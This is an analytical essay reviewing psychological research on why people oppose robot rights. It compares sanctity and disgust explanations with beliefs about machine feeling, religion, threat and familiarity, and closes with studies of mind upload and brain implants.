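| Acting on moral judgments | +23.7 |
| Expressing emotions | +22.1 |
| Recognizing emotions in others | +18.4 |
| Cooperating with humans | +17.6 |
| Humanlike body, compared with no body | +15.9 |
| Trying to avoid damage | +12.2 |
| Using human language | +11.3 |
| Autonomy | +10.6 |
| Complexity of its program | +9.1 |
| Intelligence, "to a great extent" compared with "somewhat" | +8.4 |
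| Social companionship, compared with other purposes | +8.2 to +11.5 |
| Robot-like body, compared with no body | +6.6 |

A humanlike body made people more reluctant to harm a machine, raising the machine's chance of being chosen by 9.3 points more than a robot-like body did. A simple category-violation view predicts the opposite, so this is the most direct evidence so far against that view.

These results do not rule out the boundary view. Participants read the words "human-like physical body" but did not see an eerie android. The published analysis has no measure of sanctity or disgust sensitivity, so the average could hide a minority who are repelled by humanlike machines. The task also required participants to choose between two machines even if they thought it would be fine to smash either, so a large effect on these choices need not mean much support for rights.

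The results only partly support the mind-belief view. Expressing emotions had one of the two largest effects, as the view predicts. Ladak and colleagues wrote of expressing emotions rather than feeling them because some people think machines cannot feel, but respondents could still infer feeling from the behaviour. However, cooperation mattered more than avoiding damage, even though an uncooperative machine could suffer as much as a cooperative one. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people see AI as threatening and give it moral consideration only if it means well. If so, people care about what a machine might do to them as well as what it might feel.

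It is also unclear why the body mattered. Ladak and colleagues doubt that people used it to infer a mind, because the descriptions already included other signs of one. They suggest that people may simply be biased toward things that look human. But in research described by Scientific American, people more readily attributed conscious feelings to a creature with a humanlike body, even after the researchers controlled for whether it had a brain or a computer processor. The body may therefore have influenced people's judgments partly by leading them to believe the machine could feel.

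### Whether disbelief is a rationalization

The main objection to the mind-belief view is that it may reverse cause and effect. Someone who already wants to keep machines out of the moral community has a motive to decide that they feel nothing. Similarly, meat eaters attribute less mind to cows and sheep when reminded that the animals will be killed for food. People also sometimes see one another as cold, rigid and inert, which psychologists call mechanistic dehumanization. De Graaf and colleagues detect a similar tendency in their least favourable cluster's view of robots. But applying the comparison to robots assumes part of what is in dispute, because a person who calls a robot cold and inert may be right.

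If disbelief in robot feelings is a rationalization, it will correlate with opposition to robot rights without causing it. The answers of the least favourable cluster, 93 people or about a fifth of the sample, give this objection some support. People who oppose robot rights only because robots feel nothing should stop opposing them when asked to suppose that robots feel pain. The people in this cluster mostly did not, and they rated the compassion reasons at only 2.47. Some of them may have found the supposition too far-fetched and answered about the robots they know, and De Graaf and colleagues acknowledge that people may have interpreted the conditional wording differently.

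There is also weak evidence against the idea that traditional values lead people to deny that robots feel. In a supplement to their study, Gray and colleagues compared more religious respondents with less religious ones, and Republicans with Democrats. If the idea were right, the more religious respondents and the Republicans should have given Kismet lower scores for experience. The only difference the supplement describes for the robot is that Republicans gave it less agency. The evidence is weak because Kismet's scores for experience were already low and had little room to fall.

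The usual reply to the objection is that many experts, who have thought about the question more carefully than most people, also doubt that machines feel. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 adults representative of the US population. They told respondents that a system with subjective experience has its own viewpoint on the world, with perceptions and with feelings such as pleasure and pain. The median researcher put the chance that AI systems already had it at 1%, and the median member of the public said 5%. For 2034 the medians were 25% and 30%, and for 2100 they were 70% and 60%. The survey ran in May 2024, so the 1% and 5% estimates are for considerably weaker systems than today's.

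AI researchers are not necessarily experts on consciousness, but people who study it have reached similar conclusions. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) reports that a team including neuroscientists and philosophers checked AI designs against six scientific theories of consciousness and found no strong candidate for consciousness, though the team thought future systems might qualify. A minority disagrees, including the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini, who argue that some language agents may already be conscious if global workspace theory, a leading theory, is correct. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) warns that every current method of assessment rests on contested theories and gives fragile results.

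Doubt about machine feeling is therefore reasonable, but people can hold a reasonable belief for bad reasons. It would be a clue that some do if the public denied machines' capacities much more firmly than specialists. Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups' median forecasts of when AI will have experience. But the public gave a median chance of 25% that AI systems will never have it, compared with 10% among researchers. The gap is wider over creativity. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) surveyed 212 members of the public and 76 AI practitioners, most of them in Europe. They found that 74% of the public strongly believed that AI cannot be creative, compared with 32% of practitioners. Some of the public may be protecting a trait they regard as human. Loakman and Lin suggest a more innocent reason, that practitioners are more willing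 to count any novel output as creative.

Researchers could test for rationalization more directly by describing the same machine to two groups and telling only one group that the machine will gain legal rights if people judge that it can feel. If that group rated the machine as less able to feel, the prospect of rights would have lowered the rating. No published study appears to have done this with robots.

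### Predictions for people who accept that a machine feels

If disbelief in machine feeling explains opposition to robot rights, opposition should be much lower among people who accept that a machine feels. In the regression equation for the boundary view, the coefficient for belief in machine feeling (b₃) should be large and negative, while those for sanctity (b₁) and disgust sensitivity (b₂) should be close to zero. But b₁ would also be close to zero if sanctity concerns worked by making people disbelieve in machine feeling. An experiment avoids this problem by giving some people better evidence that a machine feels. On the mind-belief view, this evidence should reduce opposition about as much among people with strong sanctity concerns as among everyone else, provided that it convinces both groups equally, whereas on the boundary view it should reduce opposition less among people with strong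 sanctity concerns.

Opposition may not fall until people think it fairly likely that machines can feel. Dreksler and colleagues also asked how confident people would need to be that an AI system had subjective experience before granting it at least some moral consideration. The median was 67% for the public and 65% for researchers, far above the 5% and 1% chances they gave for existing systems and still well above their forecasts for 2034. Individuals will differ, but raising someone's estimate from 5% to 30% might change their view of robot rights very little, while raising it from 50% to 80% might change it a great deal.

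What AI systems can do may also affect whether people credit them with feeling. In the same survey, most of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. No more than half of the researchers thought so for any task on the list. If AI does such work well, people who think the work requires feeling will have to either credit the AI with feeling or stop believing that the work requires it. The mind-belief view predicts less opposition to robot rights only from those who credit the AI with feeling.

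The prediction applies most clearly to protection from suffering. Young children feel pain and cannot vote, so a person can consistently believe that a robot feels and still refuse it the vote. Low support for personhood or political rights is therefore weak evidence against the view, even in surveys that tell people to assume sentience. Support for a right not to be made to suffer is a much better test, because a person who believes that a machine can suffer and still opposes that right cannot justify their opposition by saying that the machine can't be harmed.

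## The view that purity scores stand in for politics, threat or unfamiliarity

Suppose a survey found that people with high sanctity scores opposed robot rights more than people with low scores, even among those who agreed about what robots can feel. This would confirm the boundary view's main prediction, but a sceptic could still argue that purity played no part. High scorers might also be more religious or conservative, more afraid of what machines will do to people, or less comfortable with unfamiliar ideas. Any of these differences could produce the correlation even if no respondent thought of robot rights as impure.

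### About nine meanings of purity

A sanctity score may not measure a single thing. In *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*, Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues (2022) reviewed 158 articles from 1990 to 2019 that defined moral purity, 135 of which also measured it. They found about nine meanings, and the average definition combined 3.55 of them. In 116 of the papers, the definition and the measure did not fully match, as when researchers define purity in terms of the soul but measure it with questions about germs.

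The table gives the share of papers that used each meaning. The last column gives a rough answer to whether someone who cares about purity in that sense would have a reason to oppose robot rights, a question Gray and colleagues do not consider.

| Meaning of purity | Share of papers | A reason to oppose robot rights? |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding what disgusts people | 86.7% | Only if robots disgust them |
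| Avoiding germs | 81.6% | No |
| Chastity and sexual taboos | 78.5% | No, though relevant to sex robots |
| Keeping to the natural order | 55.0% | Yes |
| Respecting God | 51.3% | Perhaps, if only God should make persons |
| Protecting the soul | 50.0% | Perhaps, if only humans have souls |
| Self-control | 25.3% | No |
| Not being immoral in general | 23.4% | Only if they already think robot rights immoral |
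| Not thinking immoral thoughts | 15.2% | No |

The natural order is the meaning of purity most relevant to robot rights, but only about half of the papers used it. Someone can score high on the usual purity questionnaire by valuing chastity and God's approval, without caring much whether things are natural.

Gray and colleagues trace the confusion to how researchers use the word "purity". About three-quarters of the definitions contrast purity with harm, so it ends up covering whatever people condemn without an obvious victim, even though those acts may have little else in common. Other moral concepts are vague too, but purity seems vaguer. Americans rated pairs of purity violations as less similar (2.27 on average) than pairs of harm violations (2.76) or loyalty violations (2.89).

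The boundary view is meant to explain why people oppose robot rights, but a correlation with a score that mixes concerns about chastity, germs and God cannot show which of them matters. Such a score can still be useful for prediction, just as doctors can predict falls from a general index of frailty without knowing whether a patient's eyesight or leg muscles are to blame.

### Disgust and perceived harm

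Gray and colleagues also doubt that disgust has a special connection to purity. They cite a meta-analysis of experiments that used foul smells, dirty desks or unpleasant videos to make people feel disgust before asking for moral judgments. The disgust made judgments harsher by only 0.11 standard deviations. After a correction for the tendency to publish significant results, the effect was −0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.10. In another study, people who listened to recordings of purity violations made angry faces and smiled, each more often than they looked disgusted.

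These findings mostly concern passing disgust rather than disgust sensitivity. A bad smell may not change someone's opinion of robot rights, even if people who have always been squeamish tend to hold different opinions from everyone else.

Kurt Gray and his colleagues prefer to explain condemnation by perceived harm. Gray has a stake in the dispute because he helped develop the theory of dyadic morality, which holds that people condemn an act when they see someone damaging a vulnerable victim. In research he and his colleagues cite, ratings of acts' harmfulness and impurity correlated at .89, and participants rated the supposedly harmful acts as more impure than the supposedly impure ones. On this account, a person who calls robot rights degrading may partly mean that someone will get hurt. For instance, a person who expects companies to blame their robots for accidents might support robot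 rights if the law kept the companies liable.

A defence of moral foundations theory on the website of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology accuses Gray and his colleagues of a "bait-and-switch" in several earlier papers. According to this defence, they define harm broadly enough to include spiritual offences, then compare this flexible theory with a caricature of moral foundations theory in which each foundation is an isolated mental module. The criticism has some force for robot rights, because if degrading humanity counts as harm, nearly every purity objection is also a perception of harm, and no survey could tell the two explanations apart. A survey could distinguish them only if harm meant something people can check, such as injuries or lost jobs.

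### Impure or just strange

In 2015, Gray and Keeney raised a simpler objection, that the purity violations in psychologists' studies are weirder than the harm violations. Eating pizza off a corpse, one of the standard examples, is very unusual and less serious than murder. According to Gray and colleagues, differences between judgments of harm and purity disappear when researchers control for how weird and how severe the acts are. Legal rights for machines are also strange to anyone who has never considered them. If people with high sanctity scores dislike strange ideas in general, they will probably dislike the idea of robot rights.

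Rottman and Young (2019) offer evidence that purity is a distinct kind of concern. They found that the amount and frequency of an act strongly affect how people judge violence and maltreatment, but affect judgments of sacrilege and deviant sex much less. Starving many goats seems worse than starving one, for example, but people condemn a man who has sex with a goat even once. Gray and colleagues reply that people can infer a lot about someone's character from a single very unusual act. Researchers who run such experiments sometimes choose not to match the acts for strangeness because they consider it part of what purity violations are. The results therefore fit either explanation.

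The method could still help in studying opposition to robot rights. Someone who objects on grounds of purity should object to Saudi Arabia's one robot citizen, Sophia, almost as much as to a million, while someone who worries about jobs or elections should object far more to the million.

Other researchers have tried to measure the influence of strangeness directly. Liuzza, Olofsson and colleagues (2019), in *Body Odor Disgust Sensitivity Predicts Moral Harshness Toward Moral Violations of Purity*, describe an analysis that removed the weirdest items from measures of disgust sensitivity. Disgust sensitivity still predicted condemnation of purity violations better than condemnation of other violations. However, removing those items did not make the acts being judged any less odd. A better test of the objection measured people's sensitivity to deviance, which should predict harsher judgments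 if oddness alone provokes condemnation, and found no association with moral condemnation.

Liuzza and colleagues also ran their own study with 632 people from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants rated how disgusting they would find 12 encounters with body odour, such as standing next to a stranger in a sweaty T-shirt. They then judged four scenarios involving harm, such as a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler, and four involving purity, such as a man having sex with a frozen chicken before cooking it for dinner.

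On a seven-point scale, the purity violations provoked more disgust (6.02) than anger (4.22), while the harm violations provoked slightly more anger (5.36) than disgust (5.03). Participants who were more disgusted by body odour rated the purity violations as more morally wrong (r = .39), and they also condemned the harm violations more. The association was stronger for purity, but the interaction coefficient was only 0.03. Given how Liuzza and colleagues coded the scenarios, the slopes differed by about 0.06, so a typical gap between people in body odour disgust affected judgments of purity by about 0.06 standard deviations more than judgments of harm.

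This small difference remained when Liuzza and colleagues controlled for general emotional reactivity. It disappeared when they added the pathogen items of the Three-Domain Disgust Scale, but the two disgust measures correlated at .69, so the model was unlikely to separate their effects.

To check whether weirdness explained their results, Liuzza and colleagues asked participants how likely they would be to show the person in the scenario that the behaviour was inappropriate. The purity violations scored lower (4.81) than the harm violations (5.18), so they concluded that weirdness probably does not explain the results. They admit that some participants may have taken "inappropriate" to mean "wrong". The question also measures willingness to confront a stranger, and most people would find the man with the frozen chicken extremely weird but still not want to confront him.

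Several of Liuzza and colleagues' predictions failed. For example, they expected people with high body odour disgust to react to purity violations specifically with more disgust, but the trait predicted anger slightly better, perhaps because the disgust ratings were already near the top of the scale. The trait also predicted ratings of wrongness better than ratings of inappropriateness, but the difference was no larger for purity than for harm. They note that Mechanical Turk workers are not representative of the population and that the study did not expose participants to any odours. Some high scorers may just see squeamishness as an appealing trait.

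The study provides fairly good evidence that squeamish people judge more harshly in general, but much weaker evidence that they are especially harsh about purity. A study of robot rights could avoid the problem with the inappropriateness question by asking people directly how strange the idea seems. Another useful check would be to measure familiarity with science fiction, as researchers have done in studies of mind upload.

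### Religion and politics

Of the questionnaire's six sanctity items, one concerns chastity and another concerns whether God would approve. Religious people and conservatives tend to value chastity more, so they will score higher on sanctity even if they are no more concerned about purity in general. Gray and colleagues point out that the item about God makes it hard for atheists to show that they care about purity. They suggest that a questionnaire about yoga and juice cleanses would make purity look like a liberal concern. Liberals already appear more concerned with purity when researchers ask about environmental damage instead of sex.

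Religious people may also oppose robot rights for reasons other than purity. They may believe, for example, that only beings with souls can feel, which would make their opposition a case of the mind-belief view. The invented figures below show how this could create a misleading correlation between sanctity scores and opposition. They cover 200 people, half of them religious. Most of the religious people have high sanctity scores and most of the others have low ones. Each cell gives the number who oppose robot rights.

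| | High sanctity | Low sanctity | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious | 56 of 80 (70%) | 13 of 20 (65%) | 5 points |
| Not religious | 8 of 20 (40%) | 28 of 80 (35%) | 5 points |
| Everyone | 64 of 100 (64%) | 41 of 100 (41%) | 23 points |

In the bottom row, opposition to robot rights is 23 points higher among people with high sanctity scores than among people with low scores. Among equally religious people, the gap is only five points. Most of the 23-point gap exists because the high-sanctity group contains 80 religious people and the low-sanctity group only 20. Sanctity and opposition correlate at .23 in the whole sample but at about .04 within each religious group. Controlling for religiosity in a regression makes the same kind of comparison.

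People who disapprove of stem-cell research tend to have high sanctity scores, but Gray and colleagues cite research suggesting that religion contributes to both and that purity does not explain the disapproval. Likewise, Waytz and Young's result for donations to genetically modified rice did not hold up once they controlled for religion and politics.

The same doubt applies to the body odour study. Body odour disgust correlated at .25 with right-wing authoritarianism, a measure of support for traditional authority and social order. Liuzza and colleagues adjusted for age, gender and education but not authoritarianism. They had planned to test whether authoritarianism and a liking for order linked disgust to moral judgment, but dropped the test when an earlier prediction failed.

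Controlling for religion and politics can also hide a real effect of purity concerns. If these concerns draw people to strict churches or conservative parties, then religion and politics are part of how purity affects their opinions, and holding them constant removes that part of the effect from the estimate. Liuzza and colleagues left the sexual and moral parts of the Three-Domain scale out of their models for a similar reason.

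Researchers could also drop the items about God and chastity and keep the one about unnatural acts. If that item predicted opposition to robot rights on its own, religiosity would be a less likely explanation, though the item's overlap with that opposition would still be a problem.

### Threats to human identity, jobs and safety

People may also oppose robot rights because they feel threatened. Psychologists have found that people like their own group to be distinct and become uneasy when another group seems too similar. They also react harshly to impostors. In one study, gay participants thought that a straight person who claimed to be gay blurred the line between the groups. Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten (2016), in *Blurring human–machine distinctions*, proposed that humanlike robots pose the same kind of threat to humans as a group. An android that could pass for a person would be an extreme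 impostor.

Two studies used photographs of nine robots to test whether people find robots more threatening when they look more human. Three of the robots were mechanical, including a snake robot, three were humanoids, which had a roughly human shape but were plainly machines, and three were androids built to look like people. In a pilot study, 24 people rated how much the robots resembled a human on a seven-point scale, and the averages were 1.10 for the mechanical robots, 3.76 for the humanoids and 6.51 for the androids. In the first main study, 182 participants each saw one type and rated how much damage such robots might do to humans and human identity. In the second, every participant judged all three types.

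In both studies, participants expected the most damage from the androids and the least from the mechanical robots. Ferrari and colleagues also measured how much mind and human nature participants attributed to the robots in the first study, but the robots' appearance, rather than these attributions, accounted for the damage people expected. In the second study, participants thought androids did the most to undermine the distinction between humans and machines, and this perception statistically explained why they expected more damage from them. Later studies have found the same pattern. However, believing that androids blur the line between humans and machines is close to believing that they damage human identity, so part of the link may come from the similarity of the questions.

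Neither study asked about rights. Ferrari and colleagues mention a survey by Enz and others that came closer. People in that survey responded negatively to scenarios where robots worked as schoolteachers or had the same rights as humans, such as citizenship. A robot teacher could threaten jobs as well as human identity, and citizenship could provoke any of the objections considered so far.

Feeling threatened by robots also doesn't necessarily lead people to treat them badly. Yogeeswaran et al. cite research in which people vandalised humanlike robots less, and treated them less harshly, than machinelike ones. A person could worry about what androids mean for humanity and still think it wrong to damage one.

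Realistic threats are threats to jobs, resources and safety, as distinct from threats to identity. *Can we control it?* (Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck, 2017) found that people saw seemingly autonomous robots as a threat to human identity and uniqueness as well as to safety and resources. This is relevant to robot rights because some rights would make robots more autonomous. A robot with a right to refuse orders is harder to control, so someone could oppose that right out of concern for safety, whatever their sanctity score. Sanctity scores could still correlate with such opposition, for instance if people with traditional values also worry more about losing control of technology.

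### How a distinctiveness threat differs from disgust

Human distinctiveness threat is easy to confuse with disgust at a category violation because both are reactions to a machine that blurs the line between human and machine. People who feel a distinctiveness threat mind that the machine makes humans seem less special, while people who feel disgust mind the machine itself. They might feel the same disgust at a pig that violates the dietary rules of Leviticus, even though the pig doesn't threaten human uniqueness.

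The two explanations make several of the same predictions. Both predict more opposition to machines that look more human, so Ferrari and colleagues' results fit either one. Ferrari and colleagues did not measure disgust sensitivity or sanctity, which might have helped to separate the explanations. Under both, evidence that a machine can suffer could also harden opposition, because a suffering machine is more like a person. A religious person who believes that God gave humans a special place in creation may score high on sanctity and feel threatened by androids for the same reason, which would make the two explanations even harder to separate in a survey.

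The explanations make different predictions about who will be most opposed to robot rights. If distinctiveness threat is responsible, people who care more about human uniqueness should be more opposed, and disgust sensitivity should add little predictive power once researchers control for that concern. Pauketat and Anthis have measured identity threat in research on the moral consideration of AI, but separating its effect from that of disgust would also require a disgust scale.

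The disgust and threat explanations also predict different reactions to some machines. A robot dog with warm skin and wet eyes mixes animal and machine but poses no obvious threat to human uniqueness, so people who are easily disgusted should dislike it more than others do, while people who value human uniqueness need not mind it. A text-only program that writes better novels than any human would provide the opposite test, because people would find little about it disgusting but a good deal threatening.

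## Sanctity and disgust as predictors of condemning mind upload and brain implants

Mind upload is the hypothetical copying or transfer of a person's mind to a computer or other medium. If sanctity concerns and disgust sensitivity make people want to keep humans and machines separate, they should predict who condemns mind upload, even among people who are equally religious and equally familiar with the idea.

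In *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*, Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues (2018) looked for predictors of condemning mind upload in four studies, one in the United States and three in Finland, with 952 participants. Participants read versions of a story that the roboticist Hans Moravec sketched in 1988. In the story, a scientist injects himself with tiny machines that enter his brain and replace his neurons one at a time while a computer copies what each neuron does. After replacing the last neuron, the machines shut down, his body falls limp to the ground, and he wakes up inside the computer.

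Participants then rated about ten statements, such as "What the scientist did should be illegal", and the researchers averaged the ratings into a score from 1 to 7. High scores mean disapproval in the American study but approval in the Finnish ones, because of a difference that arose in translation. A positive coefficient for sanctity in the American study therefore means the same as a negative one in the Finnish studies. The figures below reverse the Finnish signs, so a positive number always means more condemnation.

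### Sanctity after religion and science fiction

The American study, which Laakasuo and colleagues call a pilot, recruited 268 people through Mechanical Turk. The researchers added predictors to a regression in stages and recorded how much of the variance in condemnation the model explained at each one (R²):

1. Age and gender explained 3%.
2. Education and socioeconomic status raised this to 5%.
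3. Religiosity and interest in science fiction raised it to 17%.
4. A test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes added nothing.
5. The five moral foundations raised it to 23%.
6. Dropping the predictors that were not significant left religiosity, science fiction interest and sanctity, which together explained 20%.

In the final model, each additional point on sanctity predicted 0.25 points more condemnation of the scientist (95% CI 0.14 to 0.35). The estimate was 0.19 in the model with all predictors, including the other four foundations. Religiosity also predicted condemnation, but its coefficient fell from 0.18 to 0.10 when the foundations were added, so religiosity and sanctity partly accounted for the same differences between people. The sanctity measure was also more reliable here than usual (alpha = .80).

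The next two studies took place in a public library in Espoo, near Helsinki, and the last was an online survey of Finnish university students. The table gives the final model from each study. A dash means the model did not include the predictor.

| Study | Sanctity (95% interval) | Sexual disgust (95% interval) | Science fiction interest | Also in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 268 Americans | 0.25 (0.14 to 0.35) | – | −0.10 | Religiosity |
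| Study 1, 160 library visitors | 0.23 (0.01 to 0.46) | – | −0.24 | Care, authority, traditionalism |
| Study 2, 221 library visitors | 0.27 (0.11 to 0.43) | 0.20 (0.08 to 0.32) | −0.29 | Care, death anxiety |
| Study 3, 303 students | 0.14 (0.00 to 0.28) | 0.17 (0.05 to 0.28) | −0.21 | Nothing else |

Sanctity predicted condemnation every time, which is more consistent than most findings in this area. However, the results of Studies 1 and 3 are fragile, because their intervals only just exclude zero. In Study 1, the association was not quite significant (p < .07) until the researchers removed the weaker predictors, and removing predictors because they are not significant makes the remaining ones look more certain than they are.

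Several alternative explanations had little support. Study 1 measured six broad personality traits, including openness to experience, and none was associated with approval. Of the ten basic values it measured, only traditionalism was associated with approval, and sanctity still predicted condemnation (0.23) with traditionalism in the model. In Finland, religiosity was no longer a predictor once the moral foundations were included. Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that being religious means something different in a largely secular country.

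They treat the results for care and authority as false positives because these did not recur. They point out that with 12 predictors and the usual threshold for significance, the chance of at least one false positive is about 46%. This explanation seems right for authority, which mattered only in Study 1, but it is less convincing for care, because people who cared more about harm condemned the scientist more in both library studies. In the student study, the estimated association was 0.08, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.22 that overlaps the one from Study 2 (0.08 to 0.43). Some people may have condemned the scientist simply because they thought he was hurting himself.

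In the full story, which the team published with a later study, the scientist, Henry Willington, skips the permits for human experimentation because they would take too long. This could give readers who value rules another reason to condemn him, even if they don't object to mind upload. The earlier versions were based on a draft by the same writer, so they may have had the same problem.

The sanctity item about unnatural acts may also explain some of the association, since uploading a mind to a computer is highly unnatural.

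### A computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain

Study 1 was also an experiment, in which Laakasuo and colleagues randomly assigned each of the 160 visitors to read one of four versions of the story. The scientist's mind went into a computer, an android body, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain. Condemnation did not differ significantly between the four versions (F = 1.45), although the researchers had reasoned that people might be more tolerant of the android and the chimpanzee because they are more like us.

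On their reading, people condemn transferring a mind, wherever it goes. If so, leaving the human body matters more than what the new body is made of. This would count against the view that people object to machines in particular, since a chimpanzee's body is flesh and blood. It would fit better with Douglas's idea of pollution, because a man in a chimpanzee's body belongs to two categories at once, as does a man in a computer.

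The null result is weak evidence for this reading. With about 40 people per version, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two versions only if their averages differed by at least roughly 0.63 standard deviations. That is about half the gap in pathogen disgust between a typical person and someone at the 90th percentile. The study could easily have missed a smaller difference, and a real preference for the chimpanzee over the computer could be that small.

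Every version of the experiment's story also involved machines. The versions were otherwise identical, so even the scientist who became a chimpanzee had first let machines replace his neurons. A fairer comparison would move his mind without machines, perhaps by transplanting his living brain, though readers might find that disgusting for other reasons.

People could also differ in ways the average doesn't show. The boundary view predicts that sanctity concerns matter more when the mind ends up in a machine than when it ends up in an animal. Testing this requires comparing the slope for sanctity across the four versions, but the published regression combines them. Even with separate slopes, 160 people would have been too few, because comparing slopes takes more participants than comparing averages.

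### Brain implants and the limit of human ability

Studies of brain implants also test whether people object to machine parts. In *Treatments approved, boosts eschewed*, Koverola, Kunnari and colleagues (2022) ran six experiments with stories that varied how much a brain implant improved someone's memory, general intelligence or emotional stability. Participants generally approved of implants that relieved an ailment, and even of those that raised someone to the best level a human can reach. They were more opposed to implants that gave superhuman abilities.

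All of these people had a machine in their brain, yet participants drew the line closer to the limit of human ability, so machinery inside the body can't have been their main objection. This fits an aversion to playing God, but also a worry about unfairness, since a colleague with a superhuman memory would be hard to compete with. The result gives some support to the idea that what a body is made of matters less to people than whether someone remains an ordinary human, although the obvious benefit of treating an illness could also outweigh distaste for an implant.

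Condemnation of brain implants was associated with sexual disgust and with the binding foundations (loyalty, authority and sanctity), both of which Koverola and colleagues describe as typical of a conservative worldview. The result for the binding foundations is less specific than the upload results because it combines all three, so it could reflect respect for authority as much as sanctity.

### Sexual disgust without a fear of germs

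People might dislike the thought of tiny machines in the bloodstream because it reminds them of infection, so the pilot study included a questionnaire on perceived vulnerability to disease. It measures how easily people think they catch illnesses and how much germs bother them. Neither part predicted condemnation. The needle itself might also have been disgusting, so in Study 2 the scientist swallowed the machines in a capsule instead of injecting them. Sanctity predicted condemnation as well as it had before.

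Study 2 also added the Three-Domain Disgust Scale. With all three kinds of disgust in the model, sexual disgust predicted condemnation (0.18), but moral and pathogen disgust did not (both −0.06). The researchers ran Study 3 partly to check this result, and it found the association with sexual disgust again.

In *The dark path to eternal life*, the same team (Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues, 2021) repeated the test with 1,007 native English speakers from Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. They had predicted the link with sexual disgust in a plan registered before they collected data. Approval of upload correlated at −.32 with sexual disgust but at only −.08 with pathogen disgust. Conservatives opposed upload more than liberals did, but sexual disgust still predicted opposition after controlling for political views. This study did not measure sanctity, so the evidence that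 sexual disgust and sanctity each predict condemnation separately comes from Studies 2 and 3.

Oddly, sexual disgust predicts condemnation of mind upload, but disgust at dog mess does not. In their 2018 article, Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that sexual disgust and the condemnation of upload are both reactions to treating a person as an object. Some items on the sexual disgust scale describe this, such as discovering that someone you dislike has sexual fantasies about you. Uploading might seem to treat the mind, which many people see as a person's essence, as a thing to move around.

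This suggestion has several problems. Of the seven items, only the ones about fantasies and about a stranger rubbing your thigh in an elevator clearly involve someone using another person. The other five, about things like watching pornography, oral sex and taking someone you have just met home for sex, measure how sexually restrictive a person is. The scientist also uploads himself by choice, so nobody uses him. If the explanation were right, the two items that involve using someone should predict condemnation better than the other five, which would be easy to check.

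The 2021 data provide another test. Participants judged 12 dilemmas, including whether to push a stranger off a footbridge to stop a trolley from killing five workmen. People who refuse often object to using the stranger as a means. If that objection explains much of the link between sexual disgust and disapproval of upload, controlling for answers to the dilemmas should weaken the link considerably. People higher in sexual disgust were less willing to make such sacrifices (r = −.25), and people who were less willing also approved less of upload. But sexual disgust still predicted disapproval after Laakasuo and colleagues controlled for the answers.

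Gender might explain the association more simply. Women score much higher than men on sexual disgust, and in Study 2 gender predicted approval before the researchers controlled for interest in science fiction. They dropped gender from the model before adding the disgust scale, and left it out of both the student study (where 221 of the 303 participants were women) and the 2021 model. Gender probably does not explain the whole association. For gender alone to produce a correlation of −.32, men's and women's views on upload would have to differ by well over a standard deviation, and the gap in Study 2 was much smaller, at 0.61 points. But leaving gender out probably made the published coefficients for sexual disgust somewhat too large.

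The absence of a link with pathogen disgust rules out a crude version of the disgust explanation, in which people reject upload because it seems infectious. It is weaker evidence against the boundary view, which is not about germs. People who worry about disease might also have a reason to want upload, since their minds would no longer depend on bodies that can fall ill, and this could cancel out any aversion they feel.

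A more basic reason to doubt that disgust drives the condemnation is that most participants reported little of it. Laakasuo and colleagues asked them to rate how disgusting or "dirty" the scientist's actions were from 1 to 7, and the average was 2.9 in the pilot and 2.7 in Study 2. A trait can still predict condemnation if a minority react strongly. But the studies give stronger evidence that people who are easily disgusted by sex condemn upload than that disgust at upload is the reason.

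### Death, suicide and the afterlife

The scientist's body stops working in every version of the story, so readers might have condemned him for killing himself. Study 2 of the 2018 research varied whether his heart kept beating after his brain activity stopped, and whether the story described how he felt after the transfer. Neither detail changed the average judgment. About 110 people read each version of a given detail, so this null result is stronger than the one for the chimpanzee, but the study could still have missed a modest effect.

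People who were more anxious about death approved more of mind upload, perhaps because they saw it as a way to avoid dying. The association was small, at 0.14 points of approval per point of anxiety, and was no longer significant once the model included sexual disgust.

The finding about suicide is harder to interpret because the abstract appears to conflict with the description of the scale. According to the abstract, people who condemn suicide were more accepting of upload, and Laakasuo and colleagues conclude that people do not see upload as a form of suicide. But all four questions on their scale express acceptance of suicide, such as "People should have the right to take their own lives", and they say that high scores mean approval of it. High scorers approved of upload more. If the description is correct, people who accept suicide also accept upload, which is the opposite of what the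 abstract reports, and some participants may have seen the scientist's upload as suicide. If the researchers reversed the scores without saying so, the abstract is right. Either way, the association disappeared once the model included the moral foundations, while sanctity still predicted condemnation.

Beliefs about what follows death also predict approval. Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023), in *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, analysed further answers from the 1,007 people in the 2021 study. Average approval was 4.58 among the 298 who thought the conscious personality ends with the body, 4.21 among the 369 who were uncertain and 3.91 among the 340 who believed it survives in some form. Even the believers' average was close to the middle of the seven-point scale, so most of the disagreement in this sample was between mild approval and mild disapproval.

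Believers in an afterlife may see no need for mind upload, but that is not a reason to condemn it. The researchers point out that people who don't need glasses don't usually think wearing them is immoral. They suggest that believers may instead object to humans making a decision about life and death that belongs to God. This is close to Waytz and Young's idea of aversion to playing God, which the survey did not measure.

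People who felt that their lives mattered in the grand scheme of things also approved of upload less (r = −.19), whatever they believed about the afterlife. The researchers suggest that such people may expect to leave a legacy and so have less use for technological immortality, or that they may see something divine in the human body and regard upload as a violation of the natural order. Only the second explanation involves sanctity. The analysis is exploratory and controls for neither disgust nor sanctity. These participants had already completed the disgust items, so including sexual disgust would have been a useful check on both this result and the one about the afterlife.

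### Familiarity with science fiction

Interest in science fiction predicted approval of upload in all four 2018 studies, and in Finland it was about as strong a predictor as sanctity. In Study 2, men's greater approval of upload was no longer significant after controlling for this interest. Koverola and colleagues found that people with more exposure to science fiction also approved more of brain implants.

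These results help to answer the objection that people high in sanctity just dislike strange ideas. Sanctity still predicted condemnation after controlling for familiarity. Someone who has read many novels about uploaded minds will find the scientist less bizarre than someone who has never heard of the idea, so if strangeness explained the link with sanctity, controlling for familiarity should have removed most of it.

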